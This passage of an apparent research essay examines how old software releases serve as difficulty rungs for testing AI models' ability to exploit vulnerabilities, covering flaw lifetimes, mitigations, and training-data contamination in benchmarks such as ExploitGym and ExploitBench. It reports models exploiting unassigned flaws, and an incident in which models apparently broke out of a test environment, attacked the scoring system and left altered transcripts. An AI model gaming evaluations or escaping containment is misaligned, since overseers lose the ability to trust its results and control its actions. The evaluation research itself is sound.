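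Hazimeh and colleagues acknowledged from the start that later changes to a program might make a reinserted bug impossible to trigger. *In the Magma chamber* (2025), a follow-up study four years after Magma's release, tested 32 of the bugs to see how often this happened. Restoring the faulty code was enough to revive 17 of them in the latest versions. The researchers revived nine more by also undoing later changes, and gave up on six when the number of changes became unmanageable. The manual work took more than a year.

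Just over half of the changes that got in the way were new checks on a program's input or better processing of it. Later programmers had in effect added a second safeguard against a flaw that was already fixed. An old bug put back into new code can therefore become harder to trigger than it originally was, or impossible to trigger, without the benchmark's users noticing.

Magma's maintainers ran into the same problem when they updated the whole benchmark. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Magma* that code changes had broken 57 of the benchmark's 138 bugs. They repaired most of these and retired 11, leaving 127. In day-long test runs, three fuzzers reached 77 of the 127 and triggered 43. The bugs they didn't trigger may be hard or impossible to trigger, and a failed run looks the same in either case.

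Automation only partly helps. Mei and colleagues used ARVO to try to put 177 historical bugs into a single version of GhostPDL, a document-processing program, and succeeded with 45. Of the 132 failures, 63 occurred because an easier bug crashed the program before the input could reach the intended one. In 42 cases the original input no longer worked, and in 27 the fix could not be cleanly undone.

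Reinserted bugs can also interfere with each other or damage the program. *In the Magma chamber* describes two bugs in the programming language Lua that required incompatible changes to the same code. Restoring one of them made most of Lua's tests fail. An old release does not have this problem, because its flaws already existed together in a usable program.

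## Is older software easier to break?

An old release can be easier to break than the current one because it has flaws that the maintainers later fixed, weaker mitigations, or flaws that are widely documented in public. Public documentation is a contamination problem, and its effect depends on the model's training data. Unfixed flaws and weaker mitigations are properties of the software, and researchers have measured them only separately.

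### Old code is different from an old release

According to a well-known result from Google (2024), code becomes safer with age, which seems to contradict the idea that older software is easier to break. Google calculates that five-year-old code in the Android operating system has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than new code. These flaws let an attacker read or change memory that a program should protect.

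But the age of code is different from the age of a release. Suppose the programmers of the photo app wrote its picture reader in 2014. By the 2024 release, people have had ten years to find and fix its flaws. The 2015 release came out after only one year, so it still has the flaws that were fixed later. So if code gets safer with age, an old release should be easier to break than the current one in the parts they share.

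Google calculated its range from estimates of how long flaws last rather than from a direct count, so the range is only as reliable as those estimates. If flaws disappear at a steady rate and last λ years on average, the share left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/λ). An average of 2.5 years gives a factor of e², or 7.4, over five years. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated an average of about four years for open-source software, which gives the lower figure of 3.4.

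The formula also leaves out new code. An old release lacks later fixes, but it also lacks the flaws that programmers introduced later, and which effect is larger depends on the project. In Android, the missing fixes should matter more, making older releases easier to break. Around 2019, its developers began to write more of their new code in languages that prevent most memory-safety flaws, while leaving most of the old code in place. By 2024, these flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24%, and the total number of vulnerabilities had fallen too. Most software has not improved in this way.

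### Fifteen releases of OpenBSD

The most detailed release-by-release evidence comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. They covered 15 releases, about six months apart, and searched the old source code by hand to find which release introduced each flaw.

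Version 2.3, the earliest release in the study, already contained 87 of the 140 flaws (62%). At least 61% of the code in the last release, version 3.7, had not changed since version 2.3, so the original code's share of the flaws was roughly in proportion to its size. The original code improved slowly. People reported 58 of its flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. Half of the 87 went unreported for more than two and a half years, and about a third of the flaws in the original code were estimated, using a statistical model, to be still undiscovered at the end of the study.

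This is good evidence that the original code became safer, but each new release also brought new flaws. Ozment and Schechter list when each flaw appeared and disappeared, so one can count how many of the 140 were in a given release on the day it came out.

| OpenBSD release | Flaws present at launch that came to light within about four years | Flaws present at launch that came to light by November 2005 |
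|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 58 | 87 |
| 2.4 | 70 | 96 |
| 2.5 | 71 | 91 |
| 2.6 | 76 | 93 |
| 2.7 | 78 | 94 |
| 2.8 | 65 | 72 |
| 2.9 | 57 | 60 |
| 3.0 | 59 | 59 |

When each release is given the same four years for people to find its flaws, OpenBSD 3.0 looks no better than version 2.3, which came out three and a half years earlier, and most of the releases in between look worse. Between versions 2.3 and 2.7, the developers fixed 29 of the flaws in the data and introduced 36 others. The counts in the right-hand column fall quickly after version 2.7, and the count for version 3.7 is only 4, but that release was about six months old when the study ended, so hardly anyone had had time to find the flaws it introduced.

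Version 2.4 added two security features, the encryption library OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, which together accounted for 5 of its 14 new flaws. Ozment and Schechter suggest that bug hunters may have searched these features more closely, so the extra scrutiny may explain part of the increase.

The counts also treat a minor flaw the same as a severe one, and nobody recorded how hard people were looking for flaws. Ozment and Schechter left out flaws that people reported in old releases if the release current at the time did not have them, which makes the old releases look more secure than they were.

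In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, with 263 flaws, and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 onwards. Known flaws per million lines fell with almost every OpenBSD release, and Firefox showed a similar pattern. But the rate in newly added code fluctuated, so they found no sign that today's developers reliably write safer code.

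Twenty-two years of data make the long-term improvement more convincing. But Shi, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that here too the newest releases look better than they are, because people have had less time to search them for flaws. Flaws per line can also be a misleading guide to how hard a program is to break. A program that doubles in size can have fewer flaws per line but more in total, and an attacker may need only one.

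### Do flaws run out?

Fixes make a release much harder to break only if they remove a good share of its flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a US government index of vulnerabilities from May 2003 to look for signs of this in four releases: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). If a release's flaws were running out, people should have found fewer over time.

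None of the four showed a clear fall. Rescorla also grouped flaws from a wider set of programs by the year they entered the software. The rate of discovery clearly fell for flaws from 1999, but not for those from 1997, 1998 or 2000.

The small numbers are a reason to doubt Rescorla's finding of no decline. The trend lines for three of the four releases did slope downwards, but by no more than chance could produce. Ozment and Schechter criticise the index because it sometimes failed to list older versions that had the flaw. This is a weaker reason for doubt because, as Rescorla points out, the error makes flaws look younger than they are, which would tend to create a false decline rather than hide a real one.

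If Rescorla is right, an old release may be only slightly easier to break than a fully patched one, because the patches removed a small fraction of a very large number of flaws. Ozment and Schechter's result for OpenBSD suggests a larger difference, but OpenBSD's developers worked unusually hard at removing flaws.

Alexopoulos and colleagues had a far larger dataset of 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. They used the history of the lines around each fix to estimate when the flaw had entered the code, and checked this method on 1,171 flaws whose origins were known. Flaws lasted about four years on average, but project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL.

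The average age of the flaws that developers fixed also rose, by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer flaws than before. If developers had been introducing few new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, the proportion of young flaws should have fallen sharply, but the distribution of ages kept the same general shape.

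They did find some signs of progress. Flaws were younger on average than the code as a whole, and in Chromium this gap grew over time. The oldest code may be running low on flaws while newer code keeps adding them. Successive releases of such a project could stay about equally easy to break, although attackers would tend to get in through newer code.

### New releases can look safer than they are

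The number of flaws people report also depends on how well they know the software. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. In 62% of the releases, the time from release to the first disclosed flaw was longer than the time from the first flaw to the second. They call the first period a honeymoon, and its median length was 110 days.

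If people found flaws at random and at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in half of all releases, so 62% is a moderate effect. Clark and colleagues attribute it to attackers needing time to learn how a new release works. They report that 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier releases, so most were not new, obvious mistakes. However, some releases shipped with a flaw that was already public. When Clark and colleagues took these into account, the typical first wait was no longer than the second.

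Whether Windows Vista or the older Windows XP looks safer depends on the period chosen. People found 66 vulnerabilities in Vista in its first year, compared with 119 in XP, which had by then been out for six years, so Vista looks safer by that comparison. But people had found only 28 in XP's own first year, which would make XP look safer.

So a short list of known flaws in a recent release is weak evidence that a model would struggle to break it. An AI model may also need much less time than a person to learn new code. If so, the honeymoon could be far shorter for an AI attacker, and records of how quickly people found flaws would be a poor guide to how hard the software is for a model to break.

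### Flaws that old and new releases share

Many flaws survive from one release to the next, and the more flaws two releases share, the less they differ as rungs. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaw lifetimes approximately follow an exponential distribution, so using their average lifetimes as λ in the same formula as before, e^(−*t*/λ), gives a rough estimate of the share of a release's flaws that should still be there *t* years later.

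| Project | Average lifetime of a flaw | Still present after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 years | 62% | 24% | 9% |
| Firefox | 3.7 years | 76% | 44% | 26% |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 81% | 53% | 35% |

By this estimate, a Linux kernel from a year ago shares about four-fifths of its flaws with the current one, while a five-year-old version of Chromium shares fewer than a tenth with its current version. Equal gaps between release dates would therefore not give equal steps between tests, and a suitable interval for a browser could be much too short for a kernel.

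The percentages are uncertain, largely because it is hard to tell when a flaw began. When a fix changes several lines of different ages, Shi, Zou and colleagues date the flaw by the newest one in their main analysis. This gives Firefox flaws a median lifetime of 308 days, compared with 1,082 days in Alexopoulos and colleagues' data. With the shorter figure, fewer than 10% of Firefox's flaws would last three years, instead of 44%. However, both studies may underestimate lifetimes, because they include only flaws that have been found, and undiscovered ones may last much longer.

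AI models have recently found some very old vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (brontosaurusrex, 2026) quotes an April 2026 passage in which Anthropic wrote that many of the zero-days Mythos Preview had found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a summary of Anthropic's findings on daily.dev lists a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD.

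The OpenBSD bug must date from about 1999, so it was probably present but undiscovered in most of the releases that Ozment and Schechter studied. It let an attacker disable a machine remotely but not take it over. The FreeBSD flaw was more serious because it let an attacker take full control without logging in. If evaluators had built a series from the FreeBSD releases of those 17 years, a model that found this one flaw might have broken all of them, including the current version. The series would then have tested only one level of difficulty, except where newer mitigations blocked the attack.

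Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar case from an actual evaluation, in which the model found a new memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and built an exploit that ran its own code on the server. The flaw affected several release lines (major versions that maintainers update in parallel), including the latest release at the time. Irregular does not name the database or give technical details, because people may still be running vulnerable copies.

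Evaluators who test old releases cannot assume that their findings are harmless. If a model breaks a five-year-old release through an unknown flaw, they have to check whether the current version has it too. If it does, the exploit is a zero-day that they need to report to the maintainers, and they should keep the record of the test private until users have had time to update. The public record may not show whether the current version is affected, since some OSS-Fuzz bugs still crashed the latest code after their supposed fixes.

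Which flaw a model uses also affects how evaluators read its score. A model that breaks an old release through a flaw still present in the current version has shown that it can find a flaw that could let it into current software. A model that uses a flaw fixed years ago has shown less. Two models could therefore break the same old releases and still differ greatly in how close they are to breaking the current version.

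### When one release fixes hundreds of flaws

Old and new releases stop sharing a flaw once the maintainers fix it, and AI can now help maintainers fix many flaws at once. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to help find 22 security-sensitive bugs that it fixed in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then identified 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's statement in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

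For comparison, Shi, Zou and colleagues' 1,630 Firefox flaws cover releases 4 to 75, or about 23 per release. If the two counts are comparable, Mythos Preview's finds led to as many fixes in one release as twelve average earlier releases combined, or more than a year's worth at the six-week release schedule of the time. The difference in unfixed flaws between Firefox 149 and Firefox 150 may therefore be larger than between two older versions released a year apart.

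Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, believes that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. If he is right, releases from before 2026 could soon be much easier to break than current ones, and Rescorla's finding that the supply of flaws barely shrinks would no longer apply to software that AI models search thoroughly.

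The 271 fixes do not show how many flaws are left, so they don't settle the question. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. That suggests the model's advantage was mainly speed, and a more capable model might find more flaws that are harder to detect. Astra did later find new flaws in unnamed browsers.

### How much mitigations matter

Studies that count flaws leave out mitigations. During the period that Ozment and Schechter examined, for example, OpenBSD's developers added randomised memory allocation and protection against one common kind of memory corruption. Both made the remaining flaws less dangerous without changing the count. Ozment and Schechter warn that their figures probably understate how much the system improved.

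ExploitGym provides the missing comparison because its defences can be switched on and off. For the Linux kernel, these defences randomise the kernel's location in memory and restrict a setting that gives ordinary programs access to more kernel features. Wang and colleagues reran every task that a model had solved with the defences off, this time with them on.

| Model | Ordinary programs, off → on | V8, off → on | Linux kernel, off → on | Total, off → on |
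|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

The defences stopped most attacks by every model, but they hurt the weaker models more. Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 kept 18% and GPT-5.4 kept 6%. The other four models lost all of theirs, so they look identical with the defences on. Easier targets can reveal differences between them. Without the defences, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four, had solved 15 tasks, while GLM-5.1, another, had solved only 4.

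The effect also varied by type of target, and differently for each model. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its successes in V8 and 25% in the kernel, while GPT-5.5 kept 11% in V8 and 36% in the kernel. The kernel counts are small, so chance may explain part of this, but the results suggest that the same defences can raise the difficulty more for one model than for another.

The table probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. Each model had one attempt per task, so some of the original successes were lucky, and the model might have failed on a second try even with the defences still off. Wang and colleagues don't report a second run under the original conditions, which would show how often this happens. But bad luck is unlikely to explain why four models went from 38 successes to none.

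For one of its V8 attacks, GPT-5.4 used a bug that had become public after the model's knowledge cutoff. The input that triggered the bug caused a crash only in a special debugging build, but GPT-5.4 turned it into a working attack on the normal build. The attack no longer worked when Wang and colleagues switched the defences back on.

Irregular's browser test calls for similar caution. Astra found a new flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and ran its own code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. On an ordinary user's computer, Astra would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

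Maintainers fix flaws continually, but a major mitigation often arrives in a single release, as position-independent code did in Ubuntu 16.10. Two neighbouring releases can therefore differ more in their mitigations than two that are years apart.

ExploitGym gives only a rough idea of how large those differences are, because switching off a defence in a recent build does not recreate an old release. The old release may have had only some of the defences, or early versions of them with their own weaknesses.

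### Does age predict difficulty?

Suppose a release has *n* flaws, and a model has the same small chance *q* of finding and exploiting each one, independently of the others. The chance that the model breaks the release is then 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Each fix reduces *n* by one, while a general mitigation reduces *q* for many flaws at once.

If *q* is 1%, the model has a 54% chance of breaking OpenBSD 2.7, which has 78 flaws in the four-year count. With the 58 flaws of version 2.3, the chance would be 44%. If *n* stays at 78 but new defences cut *q* by a factor of 3.5, as they cut Mythos Preview's total in ExploitGym, the chance falls to 20%.

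The numbers are only illustrative, because they combine two very different sets of software. ExploitGym also gives the model the flaw, so it measures how defences affect exploiting flaws, not finding them. But the numbers show why a change in mitigations can matter more than several years of fixes, and why a newer release can be easier to break.

A model also doesn't need a particular flaw to break a release. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a flaw other than the one assigned. In most such cases that Wang and colleagues examined, the model had come across a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. A release with few flaws could therefore still be easy to break if one of them was unusually useful, and no one could tell this from its release date.

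Age is therefore a weak predictor of difficulty. A release that is older by a decade or more is very likely to be easier to break, because it lacks many fixes and usually several major mitigations, but one that is older by only a year or two can easily be harder. A build's defences and the number of its flaws that maintainers have since fixed are better guides than its date, though they are still indirect. The studies of code age counted only the flaws that people reported, and none measured how much work it took to break one release compared with the next.

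## How far do later disclosures contaminate the test?

An evaluator who rebuilds a 2019 release also rebuilds its flaws. Many of these have since been found, and the maintainers have fixed them and published advisories listing the affected versions. Security researchers have often added detailed write-ups, some with working attack code. All of this may be in a model's training data, so the model could break the release by exploiting a flaw described there instead of finding one itself. That would be poor evidence that it could break the current version, where the flaw no longer exists.

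Assigning a particular flaw does not prevent this, because any of the others in the build may offer a way in.

### Older releases have a longer public record

In the OpenBSD data, public reports of flaws build up quickly. Suppose a language model in November 2005 had read about every flaw reported by then: 87 that were in version 2.3 at launch, 59 in version 3.0 and 4 in version 3.7. It can't find anything new, but it has a 1% chance of remembering each flaw and using it successfully. By the formula 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, it would break version 2.3 in 58% of attempts, version 3.0 in 45% and version 3.7 in 4%. The releases would seem to be neatly ordered by difficulty, but the scores would reflect only how much people had published about each one. Versions 2.3 and 3.0 were about level when people had had equal time to find their flaws.

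Older releases are therefore both easier and more contaminated. An old release is easier partly because it lacks later fixes, and each of those fixes is also a public clue to a flaw in the old code. A high score on an old release could come from either the low difficulty or the contamination.

Contamination can also distort comparisons between models, especially on recent releases. Most writing about a 2016 release is older than any current model, so every model could have trained on it. With a release from last year, one model's training may have ended before most of the disclosures and another's after them. The second model would have an advantage on the rungs closest to the current target, even if both were equally skilled.

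Even without an advisory, a model trained on the current source code may find the flaw by recognizing that the old version lacks a check added later. An evaluator reading the transcript would have trouble telling this from ordinary code review.

### The bug that Astra remembered

The clearest public example is the ExploitBench task in which Astra failed to exploit its assigned bug, CVE-2023-6702, but succeeded with CVE-2024-0517, which OpenAI reports Astra had "directly recalled". The build dated from just before the fix for the first bug, so it still contained the second, which, judging by its number, became public later.

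Mythos Preview had already exploited CVE-2023-6702 itself. According to Cheng and colleagues, the publicly known attacks on this bug worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had once discussed the plan Mythos Preview used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee said there was no public information on the technique. The same old build can therefore test whether one model can invent an attack, even if another model could pass by remembering it.

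Lee and Brumley took precautions against memorisation. They change the memory layout between runs and tell the model that it has "NO prior knowledge of any vulnerability" and must ignore anything it thinks it knows about one. But a model that remembers a bug can still build a new attack with the right addresses, and the instruction works only if the model obeys it. In their runs, they saw models use general techniques from training but did not see them reproduce known exploits word for word. They do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every run.

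OpenAI presents the Astra case as an example and does not say in how many tasks the model used a different bug. If this was the only one, removing it would lower Astra's perfect score by about 2.4 points, the value of each of the 41 bugs. If there were many, the effect could be large.

### Using another bug without remembering it

ExploitGym provides much more data on models that use a flaw other than the one assigned.

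| Model | Flags captured | Through the assigned flaw | Another way | Share captured another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 22% |
| All models | 575 | 369 | 206 | 36% |

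The 206 captures in the fourth column are substitutions, meaning that the model got in by a route other than the intended one. Wang and colleagues found from transcripts that the model had usually switched to a more powerful flaw near the assigned one. Less often, it abandoned the assigned flaw as unusable and searched for a new way in, by reading the source code or, in a few cases, by fuzzing the program. A model can do either without having seen the second flaw before, so the 206 captures aren't a count of remembered bugs.

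Some of the 206 captures may still involve memory. Wang and colleagues warn that models may already have been trained on information about flaws in older software, which is one reason they don't count these captures as successes. They don't report how many of the substitute flaws were public before each model's knowledge cutoff. Transcripts don't always show whether a model relied on memory. Astra named the bug it recalled, but a model that goes straight to the right function may have recalled the flaw or may have found it by reading the code well.

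The split also depends on the accuracy of the AI judges. Wang and colleagues checked two judges against human reviewers on 58 attempts. The one based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans every time. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 made only two mistakes, accepting 2 of the 28 attacks that had used an unrelated bug. Only the Claude judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If it missed unrelated attacks at the same rate there, Mythos Preview's true number of substitutions would be about 74, not 69.

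In a later test on newly disclosed V8 bugs, OpenAI found that Astra had gone beyond the assigned bug, discovering two zero-days and using them in its attacks. Nobody had published anything about those flaws, so Astra could not have remembered them.

### Five kinds of leak

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types according to which precautions can fail to prevent it. The third column below shows how each type applies to tests on old releases.

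| Type | What reaches the model | Example with an old release | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test task itself | The training data include the task or a transcript of another model solving it | Keep the task private |
| Derivative | The material behind the task | The training data include the advisory, patch or write-up for the flaw | Control where the task's material comes from |
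| Temporal | The later outcome | The training data reveal which flaws people went on to find in the release | Use flaws that became public after the knowledge cutoff |
| Distributional | The general pattern | The flaw is new but closely resembles ones in the training data | Vary the task and compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The model finds the fix in the project's history or the write-up online | Isolate the test and review the transcript |

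Keeping a test private prevents only direct leaks. An evaluator could keep the chosen release, the task and the grader secret, but the flaws in that release would still be public. Angulo and colleagues list cybersecurity among the fields where such derivative leaks are endemic, because experts have to document the correct answers before anyone can use them in a test.

Test material can also leak directly into training data. Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench's code and software packages, along with the transcripts of every publicly available model they tested. Developers of later models may have trained on these.

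Whether familiarity with a pattern counts as contamination depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Angulo and colleagues count prior knowledge as contamination only when it lets a model score by some means other than the ability being tested. Skilled human attackers also rely on known techniques, which work on current software as well as old, so a model that has learned them is more dangerous. Even remembering one specific bug gives a model a real ability to attack people who haven't updated their software. Remembering the bug becomes contamination when the evaluator uses the score to judge how close the model is to breaking the current version.

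Acquired leaks happen while the test is running, and Angulo and colleagues divide them into three levels. At the first level, the answer is already in the test environment. ExploitBench deliberately gives models the project's history up to the fix for the assigned bug. If an evaluator copied a project's whole history along with an old release, the model would also have every later fix.

At the second level, the model finds the answer on the web. Choosing a bug that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff doesn't prevent this, because the advisory is online by the time of the test. A single search for an old release could turn up a list of known flaws in that exact version. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym avoids this by running entirely offline.

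At the third level, the model breaks out of the test environment. Angulo and colleagues give the example of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which happened during a run of ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's first disclosure, the models obtained the answers by breaking out, but independent investigators found that the attack targeted the scoring system. They also found altered transcripts, so evaluators cannot rely on transcripts alone to detect such a breach.

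Test builders cannot rule out acquired leaks in advance, because these leaks depend on what a model does in a particular run. Angulo and colleagues also reject the safeguard of telling the model not to look for answers, because the result would then depend on whether the model obeys. The same objection applies to ExploitBench's instruction to ignore prior knowledge.

The five types can be hard to tell apart. Astra's recall could count as derivative, because write-ups of the second bug were probably in its training data, or as temporal, because the bug became public after the date of the build. When two outside reviewers applied a checklist based on the scheme to published evaluations, their median agreement across the checklist's items was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the 41 documents in the study addressed all five types.

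### Testing models on newer bugs

The usual check for contamination compares a model's scores on bugs from before and after its knowledge cutoff. If memory helps a lot, the score should be lower on the newer bugs. The table also includes ExploitBench and OpenAI's newer set of V8 bugs, using OpenAI's launch figures as listed by Penligent, a security software vendor.

| Test | Model | Older bugs | Newer bugs |
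|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Patch-to-PoC | "Medium" configuration | 48.3% | 45.2% |
| Patch-to-PoC | "XHigh" configuration | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| ExploitBench and OpenAI's newer set | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| ExploitBench and OpenAI's newer set | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 11.5% |

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *CyberGym* that contamination had no strong effect on their results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better on the newer bugs. GPT-4.1's success rate was more than two-fifths lower on these, which could be important or could be chance. The researchers give percentages but not group sizes. The newer groups were probably small, because only 139 of the suite's 1,507 bugs come from the batch added to make it more recent. If there were 140 newer bugs, GPT-4.1's drop would mean about 8 successes instead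 of 14, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

The models were also from 2025 and failed on about nine in ten bugs. A later model might have memorized much more, or be better at turning a partly memorized report into a working input, so the result is weak evidence about the models that evaluators test now.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful comparison in *Patch-to-PoC*. They asked models to crash the Linux kernel using 100 old bugs, of which maintainers had patched 58 before the knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024 and 42 after it. Many of these bugs had public write-ups and exploit code, so the models had a good chance of benefiting from memory. The researchers also checked that the newer group was not obviously harder. Bugs that depend on precise timing, which the models found especially difficult, made up 24% of both groups, and the main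 types of memory error were about as common in one group as in the other.

Both configurations did slightly worse on the newer bugs, by 3 and 6 points, but neither difference was statistically significant. When Pu and colleagues repeated the whole test with the XHigh configuration, its overall score fell from 56% to 52%. The effect of memory may therefore have been close to zero, but it could also have been substantial, because with groups this small, a 95% confidence interval for the XHigh result runs from a drop of 26 points to a rise of 13.

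Another result from the same study suggests that the models were not relying mainly on memory. When Pu and colleagues removed the developers' messages explaining each patch, the success rates fell from 56% to 39% and from 47% to 36%. Models that already knew the bugs well should have needed those explanations less.

CyberGym and Patch-to-PoC both count a crash as success. Memorization may matter more when the model has to build a complete attack, because that takes many more steps that a write-up could supply. But Wang and colleagues point out that many of ExploitGym's bugs have no complete public exploit, so there may often be none to memorize.

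### OpenAI's set from June to August 2026

The 20 V8 bugs in OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 61 points lower on them, but memory may not explain the whole difference.

However, the two percentages are probably on different scales. OpenAI scores ExploitBench on the combined results of five attempts at each bug, but it describes the newer results as "arbitrary code-execution rates", which suggests they measure the share of attempts that succeeded. ExploitBench's method also can't produce a score of 39.0%, because with 20 bugs and 16 capabilities each, the closest possible scores are 38.8% and 39.1%.

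If 39.0% is the share of successful attempts, the score with five attempts per bug could be much higher. With a 39% chance on every bug, Astra would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of them (1 − 0.61⁵). If it instead always broke the same 39% of the bugs and never the others, the score would stay at 39%. The comparable figure would therefore be between 39% and 92%, and partial marks could raise it further. OpenAI's system card doesn't include results for each bug, so outsiders can't tell where in that range the figure falls.

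### Difficulty or memory?

Even with identical scoring, a drop in score from older to newer bugs would combine two effects. Memory adds *R* points on the older bugs, and the model loses *H* points on the newer ones because they are harder. The total drop is *R* + *H*, and a before-and-after comparison measures only that total. If the newer bugs are easier, *H* is negative and can hide the effect of memory.

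*H* can be negative in related tasks. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review, describes a study in which models ranked vulnerabilities by urgency and did better on some that became public after their cutoff than on older ones. Memory cannot explain this improvement, which the review attributes to differences between the older and newer records.

For Astra, *H* is probably positive and may be large. The newer bugs are in Chrome releases from 2026, while ExploitBench's go back to 2023, and V8's developers have had time to strengthen its defences. In ExploitGym, switching on the optional defences stopped most V8 attacks on the same bugs, so a model's success rate can drop sharply without any change in what it remembers. The difference between a 2024 build and a 2026 build should be smaller than the one in ExploitGym, which compared builds with and without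 major protections.

OpenAI also chose its bugs differently from ExploitBench. ExploitBench's bugs came from a public tracker of V8 exploits, according to Cheng and colleagues, so people had probably already shown that many were usable. OpenAI chose its 20 for severity and recency, so a smaller share may be usable.

Sol's results fit this explanation. It lost 67 points between the two sets, slightly more than Astra. If the newer set is simply harder, both models should do worse, and the weaker one should keep a smaller share of its score. Both happened. But these results don't rule out memory, because the two models come from the same company and may share much of their training data.

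Other researchers have decided that such comparisons would be misleading. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) presents KEX-bench, a suite of 40 kernel bugs. Only three of them became public after the cutoff of any model whose cutoff the researchers could establish. The researchers declined to publish a before-and-after success rate because it would count the same three bugs repeatedly and would not separate the effect of a bug's age from the effects of its difficulty and operating system.

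### What a high score on new bugs proves

A high score on newer bugs is easier to interpret than a drop in score. If the model had no web access and nothing leaked during the test, it must have done the work itself. Astra's results on the newer V8 bugs are good evidence that it did, as are its results on Sandbox Bench, another internal OpenAI test. Sandbox Bench has 22 tasks involving software similar to what OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved 10 tasks and Sol solved 1.

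Cheng and colleagues ran a similar check with SCONE-bench, which tests models on smart contracts, blockchain programs that hold and transfer money. They used 12 contracts that real attackers exploited after 1 January 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model tested. The model had to find a flaw by itself and steal the contract's funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview broke all 12 with eight attempts at each, and took about $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. The report gives total revenue but not the number of contracts each of the other models broke. Revenue is a rough measure of skill because one valuable contract can outweigh several harder ones.

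These tests show that the models can attack flaws they have not read about, but not how much memory raised the scores on older flaws. Even if a model is highly skilled, a good part of its score on an old release can come from what it has read. Anthropic's report has no matching result for older contracts, and even if it did, the comparison would again mix the effects of memory and difficulty.

Using newer bugs also avoids contamination only temporarily. The bugs from June to August 2026 are a fair test for Astra, but the training data of a model with a later cutoff may include reports of all of them. To avoid contamination, OpenAI would then have to choose new bugs, and the next model's score would no longer be directly comparable with Astra's. Keeping the same bugs would make the scores comparable but allow contamination to grow.

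Evaluators can't reduce contamination by choosing a newer build, because that would change the rung. But old code can contain flaws that became public only recently, such as the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026. If a model had finished training before that disclosure and used the flaw offline to break a ten-year-old FreeBSD release, it could not have been remembering a public report. The risk of contamination therefore depends on when the flaw the model used became public, and the release's age is only a rough guide to that date.

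## Do published difficulty gradings match what models find hard?

Release dates are a weak guide to difficulty, so evaluators who want graded targets have used other methods. They vary how much help the model gets, score how far an attack gets, or sort targets into bands by predicted difficulty. Only prediction puts different systems on one scale, but its published results follow the expected order of difficulty least closely.

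### Grading by how much help the model gets

CyberGym and BountyBench keep the old code the same and vary how much information they give the model about it. Each suite does this in four steps, and each step adds information to the one before. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) draws its 40 flaws from 25 software projects.

| Step | CyberGym | BountyBench |
|---|---|---|
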